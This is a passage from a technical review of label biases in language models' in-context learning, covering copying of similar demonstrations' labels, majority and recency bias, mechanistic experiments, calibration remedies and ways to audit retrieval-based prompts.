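A small example shows the different roles of keys and values. In a prompt for the older model GPT-2 large, "love" and "like" are labelled "bar", "eight" and "two" are labelled "foo", and the query is "one". Yu and Ananiadou translated one head's vectors into words. At the last "foo", the value vector gave variants of "foo", and the key vector gave words such as "three", "twelve" and "infinity". The label positions accounted for 99.1% of the twelve heads' effect on the choice between "foo" and "bar".

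In Llama, swapping the labels in the prompts reduced attention to "foo" in the "foo" heads by 22% and increased attention to "bar" in the "bar" heads by 91%. The information in the values showed no such consistent pattern, which suggests that the comparison of texts drove most of the change in predictions.

This mechanism gives a simple explanation for majority bias, the tendency to predict the most common label in the prompt. Each demonstration adds its weight to its label's total, so a label with more demonstrations usually gets a larger total. To test this, Yu and Ananiadou removed one "foo" demonstration. Attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose in both models. However, they always removed the last demonstration, and they also show that position affects the weights, since moving the "foo" demonstrations to the front reduced attention to "foo" as well. The test therefore doesn't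 separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of their position.

An intervention provides better evidence. Strengthening the signal from the under-represented label shrank the accuracy changes caused by removing a demonstration. The average reduction was 29% in Llama and 15% in GPT-J, although the changes grew on one of GPT-J's five datasets.

### When all the labels are the same

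Retrieval often produces a prompt in which every label is the same. Liu studied an extreme version with six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, none of them tuned to follow instructions. The main task was the choice between "dog" and "cat" mentioned earlier, for short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy on dog descriptions, in percent, was:

| Model | Balanced labels | All eight labels "cat" |
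|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 53 | 0 |
| Pythia 1B | 56 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 70 | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86 | 0 |

The zeros show that the models repeated the label. They don't predict accuracy on a mixed test set, because every test item was a dog, and a model that always preferred "cat" would score zero on dogs and 100% on cats. The reverse test, with "dog" labels and cat descriptions, had the same result, as did sentiment, temperature and size tasks on the three models that Liu tried.

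Qwen3 8B's accuracy depends heavily on the position of the demonstrations as well as on how many are labelled "cat". A single correct demonstration placed just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. The fall from 42% with seven "cat" labels to 0% with eight looks like a threshold, but the 42% may be an average over orders that gave very different results.

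Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense. When all eight demonstrations carried "foo", models gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", models gave these five words a combined probability of 42–67%, and gave "dog", which was not among the labels, less than 0.2%. Copying one repeated word can't explain the result with mixed labels, because no word dominated. Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as the complete list of permitted answers.

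Liu used activation patching to find where this happens, copying internal vectors from a run with balanced labels into a run with the same query but repeated labels. In Pythia 1B, patching the attention output of three of the 16 layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 in the balanced run. This recovered 98.4% of the gap (95% interval 84% to 112%), and patching just four of the model's 128 heads recovered 87.6%. Yet disabling the heads that seemed to contribute most to the repeated label did not restore the right answer, so other heads must be able to produce the same effect.

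A second method, the logit lens, reads a model's intermediate vectors as if they were its final output. In Llama 3.2 1B, "dog" scored higher than "cat" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, even with eight "cat" labels, but this rate fell to 0% by layer 14. Liu interprets this as the model computing the right answer and later layers overriding it. That is less certain because the rate also fell with balanced labels, from nearly 100% to 49%, so later layers often overrode the right answer even without a one-sided prompt. Also, if all the test items were dogs here too, a general preference for "dog" in the middle layers would look the same as a correct answer.

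These experiments used toy tasks and hand-built prompts, with no retrieval. When all eight examples in a retrieved prompt share a label, that label is usually correct, so a model that repeats it is usually right. The gap between balanced and one-sided prompts also depends on tuning and prompt format. It was 18 points for an instruction-tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters when Liu used its normal chat format, and 52 to 87 points for instruction-tuned models without a chat format.

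### Copying an answer or applying a rule

On most tasks, copying a similar demonstration and applying the rule behind it give the same answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a task where the two answers differ. Each prompt defines a small invented grammar. For example, "small" might add the ending -il to a word, "big" -or, "one" -um and "many" -nak. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words and asks for the fourth, such as "big many" with the word "wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak". The closest demonstration, "big one", is "zud-or-um", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt, so memorised forms don't help.

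They measured preference with

P(copy) = p_copied / (p_copied + p_correct)

Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.70, eight scored at most 0.30, and three were in between. The six models in the copying group were five Pythia models and the smallest Qwen2.5. Size alone doesn't explain the split, since Pythia 12B scored 0.80 and Qwen3 1.7B only 0.09.

Yang and colleagues then blocked attention from the answer position to chosen words. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the closest demonstration's conflicting ending switched the model's average preference from the copied answer to the correct one. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the word "many" in the question switched the average preference from the correct answer to the copied one. Pythia's answer therefore depended mainly on the closest demonstration, while Qwen3's depended mainly on the question.

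In early training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, the closest demonstration's ending influenced the answer more than the word in the question did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. Accuracy on a choice of four answers did not pass the 25% chance level until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model took until about 3.6 trillion to write the correct form unaided in 15% of cases.

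This order is common but not universal. Of 17 training runs, seven ended above chance, and three of those met all six criteria for it. In a version that used short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2 7B's change of influence and its rise in accuracy came at about the same time.

Suppressing copying did not make a model use the rule. When Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty on its copying heads, those heads' attention to the misleading ending fell from about 0.33 to under 0.01, but the model still never wrote the correct form. But a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the correct form in 99% of cases after further training in which 3% of the text consisted of definitions of such endings followed by prompts for them. It learned a narrow skill, as its scores on five other tasks barely changed.

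By contrast, exercises built from ordinary documents raised the same base model's accuracy by 17.6 points when it classified TREC questions by type using made-up class names, but did not help it with the invented grammar. Following a prompt's labels and combining its rules therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

### Training a model to copy less

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) reduced copying from the start of training. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, HAPAX, they ignored prediction errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the same passage. This removed the direct reward for copying at 31.7% of positions. By the end of training, HAPAX's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. After 5,000 steps, a control model trained with the same number of random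 positions ignored copied as well as the ordinary one, so HAPAX's lower accuracy depended on which positions were ignored.

They tested both models with five randomly chosen demonstrations on 34 tasks that call for new answers, though in some of them the right answer can also appear in the demonstrations. They then repeated the test without any demonstration that carried the gold label. Accuracy, in percent, was:

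| Task | Ordinary, any labels | Ordinary, gold label withheld | HAPAX, any labels | HAPAX, gold label withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 32.7 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 2.7 | 17.4 | 36.8 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Average of 34 tasks | 20.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 |

Discouraging copying barely changed the average and improved several tasks in which the answer is normally a new word. In classification, the ordinary model lost almost all of its score when the gold label was missing from the demonstrations. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, as in Long and colleagues' tests where all the demonstrations came from other classes.

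Because it copies less, HAPAX scored 47 points below the ordinary model on sentiment when the right label was available. Classification requires a model to reuse label names from the prompt, so a model that avoids repeating words will also avoid the correct label. A model therefore relies partly on copying to give a usable answer, but copying can also lead it to take the wrong neighbour's label.

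The main comparison uses one training run per model, and both models are weak by current standards. Şahin and colleagues also found that HAPAX still developed function-vector heads, which condense the demonstrations into a summary of the task. Disabling these heads did more damage than disabling the heads that match repeated text.

### What separates the explanations

Copying, voting and Bayesian inference usually predict the same answer for a retrieved prompt. If seven of eight close neighbours are labelled "positive", copying the nearest label probably gives "positive", a vote gives "positive", and a Bayesian learner will infer a task in which texts like the query are positive.

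Two of the three explanations cannot account for the effect of demonstration order. A plain vote gives the same result in any order, and so does a Bayesian learner that treats the demonstrations as independent draws. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain order effects, or the small effect of random labels in some experiments. Liu's single correct demonstration was decisive at the end of the prompt and useless at the start. A vote can produce that result only if a demonstration's weight depends on its position, and Yu and Ananiadou's results indicate that it does.

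The nonsense labels can be consistent with the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner could reasonably infer that the task is to answer with one of the five words used as labels. Liu argues that these labels count against the account, because five unrelated words suggest no coherent task and a Bayesian learner should therefore return to sensible answers like "dog".

Liu's four-label experiment suggests some form of task inference. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", Llama 3.2 1B still gave "dog" a probability of 0.35 and Qwen3 8B gave it 0.41, compared with 0.56 and 0.82 when "dog" was among the labels. A vote over the demonstrations' labels would have given "dog" zero, but a model that had inferred the task "name the animal" would give it some probability. Pythia 1B gave "dog" only 0.035 when it was not among the labels.

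A sudden fall between seven and eight identical labels is also compatible with Bayesian inference. Imagine a learner that ignores the texts and starts with a 1% belief that every answer is the same, and a 99% belief that two labels are equally common. After eight "cat" labels, its belief in a constant answer is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5⁸) = 0.72

A single "dog" reduces that belief to zero. This learner would recover fully with seven "cat" labels, but Qwen3 8B scored 42%, about half its accuracy with balanced labels. A learner that allowed for occasional exceptions would change more gradually.

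The Bayesian account describes a model's output, not the order of its internal steps, so a network that fits the account could first form an answer from the query's text and then combine it with the evidence from the demonstrations. This weakens Liu's strongest claim against the account, which is that no Bayesian learner would compute the right answer and then discard it.

The invented-grammar result is harder to explain as a simple vote, because eight models preferred the ending "-or-nak" even though no demonstration contains it. These models may still be copying, but in smaller pieces and guided by the query, since attention could take "-or" and "-nak" from different lines of the prompt. Differences between models also limit how widely the evidence for copying applies. Liu's most detailed patching used a Pythia model, and Şahin and colleagues trained theirs with Pythia's settings. In Yang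 and colleagues' test, all five Pythia models preferred the copied answer, but most newer models did not.

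## Telling this bias from other label biases

A model may output the label of the demonstration most similar to the query for reasons other than similarity. That label may also be the last in the prompt, the most common one, or a word the model favours regardless of the query. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For instance, reordering the demonstrations may correct a preference for the last label, but it won't stop a model from copying the label of the closest match wherever it appears in the prompt.

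### Four label biases

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) identified three biases in GPT-3 using randomly chosen demonstrations. One is majority-label bias, a preference for the most common label in the prompt. In open-ended tasks, GPT-3 shows a related tendency to repeat answers from the prompt. When asked to supply the missing final word of a fact, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 repeated one of the four demonstrations' answers in 50.2% of its predictions, although one of those answers was right for only 24.7% of the queries.

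Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias toward the majority label. When three positive film reviews came before one negative review, the same model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) found in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* that Qwen2.5 models instead shifted away from recently seen labels, so a test for recency has to allow for both directions.

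Common-token bias is a preference for label names that occur often in the model's training text. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopaedia articles in 14 equally frequent categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, added domain-label bias, a preference that comes from the vocabulary of the task. Medical notes, for example, are full of words that go with illness, so a model may lean towards "sick" over "healthy" for every patient. Fei and colleagues measure this bias with nonsense queries:

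bias = ½ · Σ_y |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the task's texts)|

On a set of tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral", GPT-J showed no preference between the labels after random English words but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 after random words from the tweets. If no preference means a probability of 0.5 for each label, the bias toward "hate" is 0.45.

Common-token bias and domain-label bias push every query in a task towards the same label. Majority-label bias and recency bias do the same when all queries share one fixed set of demonstrations, but with retrieval, each query has its own majority label and last label. A model with a strong majority-label bias will then follow the neighbours' labels even if it never compares their texts with the query, since the retriever has already selected similar texts. Majority-label bias is therefore one way a label shortcut can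 arise, and an auditor has to find out whether the similarity between the query and its demonstrations adds to the effect.

### The "demonstration shortcut"

*Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* describes the demonstration shortcut, a model's reliance on its prior understanding of the demonstration texts. The evidence comes from four AG News prompts that had the same labels in the same order, with every label equally frequent, and differed only in what their articles tended to be about. In one prompt, for instance, most of the articles related to business, whatever their labels.

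Across 100 test articles, 25 per topic, GPT-J gave "business" an average probability of 0.34 with the business-flavoured prompt and 0.25 to 0.28 with the other three. It gave "sports" 0.30 with the sports-flavoured prompt and 0.25 with the others. The number of labels and their order stayed the same, so they cannot explain these shifts.

This can also happen with retrieved demonstrations, since they tend to share the query's vocabulary. For example, an article about a footballer's sponsorship deal might retrieve eight articles about sponsorship, all labelled "sports". A model that follows the labels will answer "sports", but one that relies on its own reading of the texts may answer "business".

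### Tests that separate the causes

Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey, distinguish "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model brings to the prompt, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the demonstrations. An auditor can look for label-name preferences by removing the demonstrations, but has to alter the demonstrations to study the effects of their labels, order and texts:

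| Suspected cause | Change | Result that points to this cause | Result if the model follows similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency bias | Reorder the same demonstrations | Predictions change with the last label | Predictions stay with the nearest demonstration's label |
| Majority-label bias | Use equal numbers of each label | The preference disappears | Predictions still favour the nearest demonstration's label |
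| Majority-label bias | Substitute dissimilar texts, with the same labels in the same order | Predictions follow the labels as often as before | Predictions follow the labels less often |
| Common-token bias | Remove the demonstrations and use a content-free query such as "N/A" | One label still gets most of the probability | No label stands out |
| Domain-label bias | Remove the demonstrations and use random words from the task as the query | One label gains probability compared with random English words | The two kinds of random words give similar results |
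| Demonstration shortcut | Keep the texts and swap the labels | Predictions stay the same | Predictions change |

Predictions may still follow the majority label when no demonstration resembles the query, because even a similarity-weighted vote then comes close to a plain count. The auditor should therefore swap the labels twice, once with the retrieved neighbours and once with dissimilar texts from the same classes, and compare how much the label-following rate rises. If it rises by 50 points with the neighbours and by 20 with the dissimilar texts, the labels alone account for about 20 points and the other 30 depend on similarity. Lyu and colleagues found that random labels do more harm on texts near the query than on random texts, which suggests that similarity often contributes.

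A more direct test uses a prompt for which the two causes predict different answers. The prompt contains one close neighbour labelled "negative" and seven unrelated reviews labelled "positive", with the neighbour in the middle so that it doesn't benefit from recency. A model that counts labels will answer "positive", and one that copies its closest match will answer "negative". The query should be a positive review, so that a model that reads it correctly isn't mistaken for one that copies.

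### Measures that can miss a label shortcut

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, propose two measures of label bias. RSD, the relative standard deviation of class accuracy, shows whether a model does well on some classes and badly on others. For C classes with accuracies acc_c and overall accuracy acc,

RSD = √((1/C) · Σ_c (acc_c − acc)²) / acc

BiasScore uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. It averages the probability of each label over the test items of each class, then averages across the classes to get p̄(y), and measures the distance from an even split:

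BiasScore = ½ · Σ_y |p̄(y) − 1/C|

RSD and BiasScore can disagree. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for every query will always answer "yes". On a balanced test it gets every "yes" item right and every "no" item wrong, so its RSD is 1, but its BiasScore is only 0.05. Reif and Schwartz found such disagreements among ten models on 279 tasks. Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore, so they recommend reporting both.

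They computed both measures with the same demonstrations for all of a task's queries. With retrieval, both can be zero even if the model copies every answer. Take 100 positive and 100 negative hotel reviews, and suppose each one retrieves seven of its eight demonstrations from its own class. A model that copies the most common label and gives it a probability of 0.875 is right on every review, so RSD is zero. Its average probability for "positive" is 0.875 on the positive reviews and 0.125 on the negative ones. These average to 0.5, so BiasScore is also zero, even though swapping the demonstrations' labels would change every prediction.

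Copying can also go undetected when it causes errors. If the neighbours mislead the model on 10% of each class, accuracy is 90% for both classes, and both measures remain at zero. Copying raises RSD only when retrieval works less well for one class than for another. For example, with accuracies of 95% and 55% on equally large classes, RSD is 0.20/0.75 = 0.27. But a preference for one label name could produce the same figure, so a high RSD doesn't identify the cause.

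### How much skewed labels matter

Reif and Schwartz also varied the balance of labels on 197 two-label tasks, using eight randomly selected demonstrations and models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Neither measure rose notably until the most common label made up more than 75% of the demonstrations, or at least seven of the eight. Random demonstrations from a balanced pool are rarely that skewed, but retrieved demonstrations often are. The labels in each prompt can therefore be skewed enough to trigger majority-label bias on most queries, even when the labels are balanced on average across all queries.

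Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, cite earlier work in which the amount of label skew that models could tolerate varied widely across models and tasks. Larger and instruction-tuned models seem less affected. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a test with four film reviews as demonstrations, in which the majority label had a weaker association with these models' predictions.

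Large commercial models still respond to skewed labels, at least on medical images. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on photographs of skin lesions. As the share of malignant lesions among the demonstrations rose, the models predicted malignancy more often, and the increase was almost linear. GPT-4o and Gemini showed a similar pattern when detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, except for two outliers where every demonstration was positive. Claude declined to answer on too many of the X-rays to give a reliable result.

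Xu and colleagues then varied the share of positive labels separately for each demographic group. When the demonstrations showed more malignant lesions on one skin tone than another, the models' predictions for the two groups differed by up to 30 points. With X-rays of men and women, the largest difference was about 10 points. Xu and colleagues suggest this effect may be smaller because the models could recognise skin tone far more accurately than sex from an X-ray.

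This looks more like following the labels of examples with a similar skin tone than like counting all the labels in the prompt. In the test set, about 25% of cases were malignant in both skin-tone groups, so the prompt labels were misleading evidence. The behaviour would be sensible if malignancy were more common in one group.

The effect of skewed labels can also be much stronger in one direction. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a judge, which decides whether another model's answers are acceptable. They kept those answers fixed and changed only the judge's four demonstrations. On two sets of questions about videos, the acceptance rates, in percent, were:

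| Judge's demonstrations | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Two of each (two different sets) | 55.5 and 55.0 | 61.5 and 66.0 |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human consensus | 56.5 | 63.5 |

A majority of "yes" labels raised acceptance far above the human rate, but a majority of "no" labels had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tended to answer "yes", so the "yes" majority added to that tendency while the "no" majority had to overcome it. Only one set of demonstrations had three "yes" labels, and it also contained a different mix of question types, but results with a single demonstration were in the same direction. An auditor who skews the labels in only one direction could easily miss the bias.

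### Collapse with balanced labels

A model can overwhelmingly favour one label even when the demonstrations are balanced. Guo and Yuan call this label collapse, where the model gives the same label regardless of the query. They tested two standard models that write from left to right and three diffusion models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps. All five have 8 to 9 billion parameters.

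The label names made a large difference. With "circle" and "square", the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. All five models worked well when film reviews were labeled "strong" and "weak". With the usual "positive" and "negative" and eight alternating demonstrations, four of the five answered "positive" for 88% to 91% of the reviews. This is surprising on such an easy task. The prompt format may be partly responsible, because an earlier version with a space after "Answer:" was biased in a different direction.

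Majority-label bias can't explain collapse when the two labels appear equally often in the demonstrations. In 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair, the model favoured the same label without any demonstrations. This resembles common-token bias, but word frequency isn't a good explanation. Where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the collapse favoured the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases.

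The order of the demonstrations sometimes determined which label a model collapsed to. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", three models collapsed to "ancient" when the two labels alternated, but all five collapsed to "modern" when the demonstrations were grouped by class.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a collapsed model scores about 50% on a balanced two-label test, the same as guessing. Guo and Yuan therefore recommend looking at the separation for each query:

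s(x) = log(P(first label | x) / P(second label | x))

A separation s of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. If s is large and has the same sign for nearly every query, the model has collapsed onto one label. With a label shortcut, s is strongly positive for queries with one kind of neighbour and strongly negative for the rest. A model that reads every query well produces a similar pattern, so the distribution of s can reveal collapse but not copying.

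### What contextual calibration removes

Zhao and colleagues' remedy for label bias, contextual calibration, uses a content-free query to estimate the bias:

1. Keep the demonstrations and replace the query with a text such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability p_cf(y) that the model gives to each label. Zhao and colleagues average this over three content-free inputs.
3. Divide the real query's probabilities by these values, and predict the label with the largest result, p(y)/p_cf(y).

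With one positive and one negative demonstration, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, so calibration made "positive" harder to predict. On AG News with four random demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%. Calibration had little room to improve accuracy where the model already did well. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

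The method depends on the dummy query being neutral, and "N/A" may not be. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its predictions towards "positive" in sentiment tasks. On three tweet datasets with large domain-label bias, this calibration lowered GPT-J's average zero-shot macro-F1 from 56.0 to 30.9. Calibrating with random words from the tweets instead raised it from 56.0 to 65.9.

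Retrieved demonstrations create a further problem. Suppose seven of a hotel review's eight neighbours are positive, and the model's output for "N/A" is 0.8 positive and 0.2 negative. Its output for the actual review is 0.7 and 0.3. Calibration gives

0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5

which rescale to about 0.37 and 0.63, so the prediction changes to "negative". This is the right correction if the 0.8 reflects a preference for the word "positive". But if it reflects the seven positive neighbours, and reviews with such neighbours really are positive four times in five, then calibration has thrown away good evidence. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

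An auditor can partly separate the two by running the content-free query with a balanced set of demonstrations. If that gives 0.6 and 0.4, the auditor needs to remove only this smaller preference. The review's probabilities then become about 0.61 and 0.39, and the prediction stays "positive".

Calibration can also fail to correct copying. The placeholder input "N/A" doesn't closely resemble any demonstration, so a model that weights demonstrations by similarity will probably predict each label roughly in proportion to how often it appears among them. If four demonstrations are positive and four negative, those predictions are even and calibration changes nothing, but the model may still copy the nearest demonstration's label when it sees the real query.

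Calibration also takes more computation with retrieval, since every query needs its own content-free runs. Tan and colleagues found that recalculating the correction for each query could lower accuracy as well as raise it. Their alternative uses the "surprise" of each demonstration's label, −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier demonstrations), which is large when the model gave that label a low probability. A small network, trained on labelled queries, turns the sequence of surprises into an adjustment for each label. Over eight datasets, it improved on ordinary prompting by an average of 4.59% for one Qwen2.5 model and 3.54% for another. Because the network is trained to produce correct answers rather than an even split between labels, it can in principle learn to keep neighbour evidence that proves reliable.

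In-Context Calibration, the remedy that *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* proposes, replaces the dummy query with the demonstrations themselves. The model labels each demonstration's text xᵢ using the other k − 1 as its prompt, then does so again with the words of xᵢ in random order. The estimate of bias is

p̄(y) = (1/k) · Σᵢ [λ · P(y | xᵢ, the others) + (1 − λ) · P(y | shuffled xᵢ, the others)]

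and the model's output for the query is divided by p̄(y), as before. With λ = 0.5 and random demonstrations, this raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 over 27 datasets from 0.48 to 0.60. With arbitrary numbers as labels, it rose from 0.40 to 0.49, so the model had become better at learning new labels.

This correction could remove too much when the demonstrations are retrieved. They resemble the query, so the model may well give them similar probabilities. If it rates both the query and the average demonstration as 85% positive, the division leaves 50% for each label, which removes the evidence in the query's text along with the bias. Reif and Schwartz's version averages the demonstrations within each label before averaging across labels, which reduces the effect of seven of the eight demonstrations sharing a label. But when all eight demonstrations have the same label, it has no estimate for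 a missing label.

Batch calibration, which Guo and Yuan also tested, avoids this problem by subtracting the average separation over the whole test set from each query's separation. It restored balanced predictions in all 45 collapsed combinations and good accuracy in 36, whereas contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration works because collapse adds nearly the same amount to every query's separation. On the 200 hotel reviews, where positive and negative neighbours cancel out, the average separation is already zero, so batch calibration would preserve the neighbours' evidence but also leave every copied answer unchanged.

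## How much of the reported accuracy depends on shared labels

An auditor may find that a model follows the labels of similar examples and that those labels are usually right. People who accept both findings can still disagree about how much the model's accuracy is worth.

### Evidence or shortcut

One view is that a similar case's label is evidence, and that retrieval is meant to use it. If a hotel sent all its past complaints about damp rooms to the maintenance team, a new complaint about damp probably belongs there too.

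Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, support this view with a proof about a simplified model that predicts by majority vote. When the n demonstrations are random, only a few of them lie near the query, so only a few labels are informative. When a retriever picks them from a large pool, all n lie near it. The excess error is the error above the lowest that any method could achieve. It is at most a constant times

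n^(−(β+1)/2 · 2α/(2α+1)) for random demonstrations

n^(−(β+1)/2) for retrieved demonstrations

Here α is larger when nearby texts have more similar label probabilities, and β is larger when fewer texts have labels that are almost equally likely. With α = β = 1, going from 8 to 64 demonstrations divides the first bound by 4 and the second by 8. These rates assume that the pool and the queries follow the same labelling rule. Chen and colleagues' label-propagation argument for agreement makes a similar assumption, that similar texts have similar labels.

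Retrieval often helps in practice as well. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5 and eight demonstrations, accuracy over seven tasks averaged 76.3% with random examples and 81.6% with the nearest ones. Half of that gain came from one task, distinguishing subjective from objective sentences, where accuracy rose from 74.0% to 92.5%.

The opposing view is that people mistake such a score for the model's own ability, and that it won't carry over to another pool. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Adding three random demonstrations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on ordinary natural language inference from 56.7% to 61.7%. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues also tested pairs of sentences that share their words but where the first does not entail the second,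 such as "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer". On these pairs, the demonstrations lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 83.8% to 38.7%, because they made it much more likely to answer "entailment". GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. The shortcut here was word overlap, not neighbours' labels, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo results show that a benchmark score can rise while accuracy on harder items falls sharply.

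Which view is right depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it measures the whole system (model, retriever and pool), a correct answer counts however the system reached it, provided the live queries and pool resemble the tested ones. If it measures the model, the demonstrations' labels are outside help. The fair comparisons are then the model's zero-shot score and a vote among the neighbours' labels, which can recover most of the gain from demonstrations by itself. If the score is a forecast for another setting, the forecast depends on how often the neighbours' labels will be correct for the query there.

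### Splitting the score by the vote

An auditor can estimate the dependence by separating the queries with a correct neighbour vote from the mismatch set, then scoring the model on each group with and without demonstrations. Let v be the share of queries with a correct vote. Let a₁ and a₀ be the few-shot accuracy (with retrieved demonstrations) where the vote is correct and wrong, and z₁ and z₀ the zero-shot accuracy on the same groups. Then

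gain from demonstrations = v(a₁ − z₁) + (1 − v)(a₀ − z₀)

Here is the calculation for 1,000 queries, with invented figures:

| Neighbour vote | Queries | Few-shot correct | Zero-shot correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 760 (95%) | 624 (78%) | +136 |
| Wrong | 200 | 80 (40%) | 132 (66%) | −52 |
| All | 1,000 | 840 (84.0%) | 756 (75.6%) | +84 |

The overall gain of 8.4 points is the 13.6 points gained where the vote is correct minus the 5.2 points lost where it is wrong. If only half the votes are correct in use, few-shot accuracy becomes 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 40 = 67.5% and zero-shot accuracy becomes 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 66 = 72%, so the demonstrations lower accuracy by 4.5 points. The two methods are equally accurate when 17v = 26(1 − v), where v is the fraction of votes that are correct, which gives v ≈ 60%.

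This forecast assumes that the accuracy within each group carries over. That is plausible if the live queries include more awkward cases of the kind already in the mismatch set. It is less plausible if the queries stay the same and the pool gets worse. Zero-shot accuracy would then remain at 75.6%, since it doesn't use the pool. The 300 queries that moved into the wrong-vote group would be ones that used to have good neighbours. Many of them would be easy, and the model might answer them correctly despite the misleading labels more than 40% of the time.

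Queries with wrong votes are also often harder, because they are ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled. In the example, zero-shot accuracy is 12 points lower on them, so misleading labels can't fully explain the fall from 95% to 40%. Comparing few-shot and zero-shot scores within each group only partly corrects for this, since demonstrations might help less on hard queries whatever their labels. To test that, the auditor can replace the wrong majority label in the prompt with the gold label, leave the texts unchanged, and count how many wrong answers become correct.

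Some of the 13.6 points may come from something other than the neighbours' labels. Long and colleagues found that demonstrations also show the model which words to answer with, so the zero-shot prompt should list the permitted labels. A further run with random demonstrations shows how much examples would have helped regardless of which ones were chosen.

Wang and colleagues report rates of corrected and overridden votes on tabular data, from which we can calculate each model's accuracy when the neighbours' vote was correct and when it was wrong. On Car, a dataset with four classes, Gemma 3 27B was right on 97% of rows with a correct vote and 56% of rows with a wrong one. On Diabetes, Gemma 3 12B was right on 71% and 43%, respectively. Without zero-shot scores for the same rows, we can't tell how much of either gap the neighbours' labels caused.

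### The same queries with another pool

The most direct test of whether a score carries over is to change the pool and keep the queries. Zhu and colleagues did this with sentences that 1,481 people had rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The raters often disagreed, and the task was to predict the rating that one particular person gave. The pool held that person's own ratings (at most 40), or those plus the ratings of 100 other people, or everyone's ratings, or everyone's except the person's own. Average accuracy over 878 people, in percent, was:

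| Demonstrations | Qwen3.5 4B, k = 8 | Qwen3.5 4B, k = 32 | Qwen3.5 27B, k = 8 | Qwen3.5 27B, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, own ratings | 51.9 | 88.3 | 54.1 | 86.8 |
| Nearest, own ratings | 83.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| Nearest, own and 100 others | 77.5 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Nearest, everyone | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 49.8 |
| Nearest, everyone else | 37.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 38.8 |

With eight demonstrations, the smaller model scored 83.1% or 37.2% on the same queries, depending on whose labels were in the pool. The larger model did better when the pool held the person's own ratings, alone or with those of 100 others, but had no real advantage when it held all the other people's ratings. A pool of everyone's ratings, which is what most people would build, gave worse results than one with at most 40 well-matched ratings.

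Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the pool's labels are an unreliable guide for a share ε of queries, any method that learns only from the pool has an excess error of at least ε/2 on some task. The proof uses two tasks with identical pools but opposite right answers on those queries. Because the pools are identical, the method behaves the same way on both tasks, so averaged over the two tasks it gets half of those queries wrong.

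The limit doesn't strictly apply to a language model, which can also use knowledge from training and a written definition. Such knowledge helped little here, presumably because general knowledge isn't enough to predict how one person will rate a sentence.

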